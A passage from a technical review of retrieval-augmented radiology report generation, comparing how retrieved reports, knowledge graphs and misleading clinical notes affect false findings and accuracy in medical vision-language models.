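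To address this problem, MMed-RAG adds training pairs in which an answer from the correct image is preferred over the same answer from a noisy image. After training, the copying rate fell from 55.1% to 28.2%.

A second measure, of how often retrieval turned right answers into wrong ones, fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. The paper defines this measure in one place as a share of the questions the model first answered correctly and in another as a share of its errors, so the size of the problem is uncertain. RULE's figures for the same collection of eye images imply that retrieval made about a quarter of the right answers wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG's accuracy was 83.6%, no better than RULE's.

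*HeteroRAG* (2025) also combines retrieval with preference training, and it raised average accuracy on three sets of medical questions from 68.3% to 79.8%. Adding the images from similar patients' retrieved reports lowered accuracy to 78.6%.

All these counts come from answers to questions. For written reports, RULE and MMed-RAG give only word-overlap scores, so they don't show that the remedies reduce false findings.

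### Reports from the wrong patient

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) counted false findings in reports written by LLaVA-1.5, a general model without medical training. For each of 100 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, the model wrote one report from the image alone, one from the image and three reports on similar images, and one from the image and three reports chosen because their findings did not match the patient's.

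| Text supplied | Label F1 | Reports with any false finding | Reports with a false finding also in the supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | none |
| Reports on similar images | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Using reports on similar images doubled F1 but also made false findings far more common. F1 alone would have made this look like a clear success.

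Some of the overlap in the last column could be coincidence, since three reports mention many findings. To check this, the researchers compared the reports written without retrieval with the texts the model would have received. Only 18% had a matching false finding. The model also copied whole phrases. With similar images, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words from the retrieved text that were not in the radiologist's report. Some of the copied text described another patient's body, such as "right breast is absent".

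Much of the harm began with the search, because on average only 27% of the findings in the retrieved reports applied to the patient. For 24 of the 28 examinations with no labelled abnormality, the search returned at least one report that described disease. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the image vectors, which reflect anatomy and how the X-ray was taken more than they reflect disease.

The experiment was close to a worst case for retrieval. The generator was weak and was not trained to use retrieved text, and the search covered only 400 examinations. The 100 test examinations also came from just 27 patients. A better retriever and a trained generator should do less harm, and RG-MVR's full system produced slightly fewer false findings than its base version.

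Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *MC-CXR* that stronger models can also follow misleading text. A radiologist selected 240 chest X-rays and rewrote the accompanying text to suggest a plausible but wrong finding. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then chose one of 12 labels for each image.

When a model had answered correctly from the image alone, adding a misleading reason for the examination changed its answer 45.6% of the time on average. A misleading earlier report did so 60.9% of the time, and a misleading preliminary note 78.1%. When the note changed an answer, the new answer was the suggested finding 85% of the time, so the models were following the text rather than picking a new answer at random.

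In the same test, adding the patient's real earlier report, which could describe findings that had since changed, turned 28.1% of the right answers wrong. Even a correct preliminary note turned 13.3% wrong, so part of the effect is instability in the answers, especially as some of the right ones were probably lucky guesses.

Following a note can be reasonable, because a colleague's note about the same patient is real evidence, unlike a report about someone else. The rewritten notes were deliberately wrong, whereas a hospital's notes are usually right. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 30.4% from the image alone, 70.8% with a correct note and 10.8% with a misleading one. If these rates carried over to a hospital, the notes would help on average if at least a third of them were correct, though patients with wrong notes would still be worse off.

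### Correct base rates, and gates

The strongest argument for adding medical knowledge is that ignoring base rates also causes errors. If the base rate is correct and the system counts it only once, the resulting probability is the best estimate from the knowledge and the image. A system that uses this probability will make fewer harmful errors on average than one that doesn't, however serious a false finding is compared with an omission.

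This cost determines the threshold. Stating a finding is worthwhile if

probability > cost of a false finding / (cost of a false finding + cost of an omission)

If a false finding is three times as bad as an omission, the threshold is 75%, and the generator shouldn't state the atelectasis at 57% even with the graph. It could write "possible atelectasis" instead. So the graph need not add false findings if the system chooses wording that matches its probabilities. Training for F1 makes this harder because it favours a low threshold.

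The base rate also has to be correct for the hospital that uses the system. If only 15% of the hospital's patients with an effusion have atelectasis, the same faint shadow raises the probability to 26%, but a system with a fixed base rate of 40% still gives 57%.

A gate is supposed to handle such cases by lowering the weight *w* when the image doesn't support the added knowledge. GraphRAG-Rad and RG-MVR both have one, but RG-MVR's retrieval module increased false findings when Fan and colleagues tested it without the other modules. To work, a gate needs a signal that distinguishes helpful from harmful text.

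Image similarity doesn't seem to predict when retrieval will add a false finding. Idoko and colleagues divided their examinations into four groups by how closely the best retrieved image matched. From the least to the most similar group, the share of reports with a false finding caused by retrieval was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. This is a problem for MMed-RAG, which drops retrieved reports after a sharp fall in similarity.

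Agreement about disease works better in principle. Idoko and colleagues measured it as

agreement = findings in both / findings in either

where one set belongs to the patient and the other to a retrieved report. Keeping only reports with an agreement of at least 0.2 reduced the unsupported findings in the retrieved text from 2.18 to 0.84 per examination, a fall of 61%. The remaining reports still covered 60% of the patient's true findings, the same share as before.

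This test used the true labels, which no real system has. When the researchers instead used the findings in the model's own image-only report, coverage fell to 16%. They propose a dedicated X-ray classifier but haven't tested one, and they didn't generate new reports with the filtered text. A classifier good enough to filter the text could also supply findings directly to the generator, as in PromptMRG, which would leave less for the retrieved reports to add.

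Another option is to train the generator to rely more on the image. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, argue that even the best search will bring in other patients' findings. Their system, VALOR, samples several reports for each X-ray, and a frozen expert model ranks them by how well they match the image. The ranking forms part of the training reward. This addresses the evidence term in Bayes' rule instead of the base rate, but the reward can only be as accurate as the expert model.

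### Generators that already know the medicine

The graph systems of 2019 to 2021 used small generators that learned most of their medical knowledge from one collection of reports. The generators of 2025 and 2026 were often trained on medical textbooks and papers, so a graph may add little new information.

In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) compared 25 language models on 104 radiology questions. The questions had no images, so the test measures the value of medical facts alone. Plain retrieval searched a radiology encyclopaedia once. A multi-step version searched separately for evidence on each possible answer and then wrote a summary.

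| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 75% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |

Small and medium-sized models gained the most. Wind and colleagues conclude that models with more than 200 billion parameters improved by less than 2%, but DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, gained ten points. More consistently, plain retrieval slightly lowered the scores of the three models in the table that were already above 80%. Each question is worth about one point, so these losses could be due to chance.

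Stronger models also made better use of the retrieved text. When it was relevant, o3 and GPT-5 answered wrongly on 2% and 3% of the questions, compared with 26% for the smallest model. MedGemma's gain shows that a medically trained model can still benefit from retrieval. These results support retrieving medical facts more than retrieving other patients' reports, because an encyclopaedia article on atelectasis contains no claim that a particular patient has it.

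The evidence for report generation is mixed. Retrieved sentences added almost nothing to RADAR's pooled F1, but using a graph to rewrite a draft raised precision by 0.05 to 0.06 in CliQ-RRG (October 2026). The two systems used different generators and added different kinds of text, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of generator benefits from added text.

These models may no longer be limited by their medical knowledge. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the best of the ten models got only 35.8% of the X-rays right from the image alone, compared with about 8% for guessing. The models were clearly poor at reading the images, although they ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have held back the strongest ones.

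If the image evidence for the rib fracture were 200 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the probability of a fracture would be 80% without the graph and 50% with it, and the generator would report the fracture either way.
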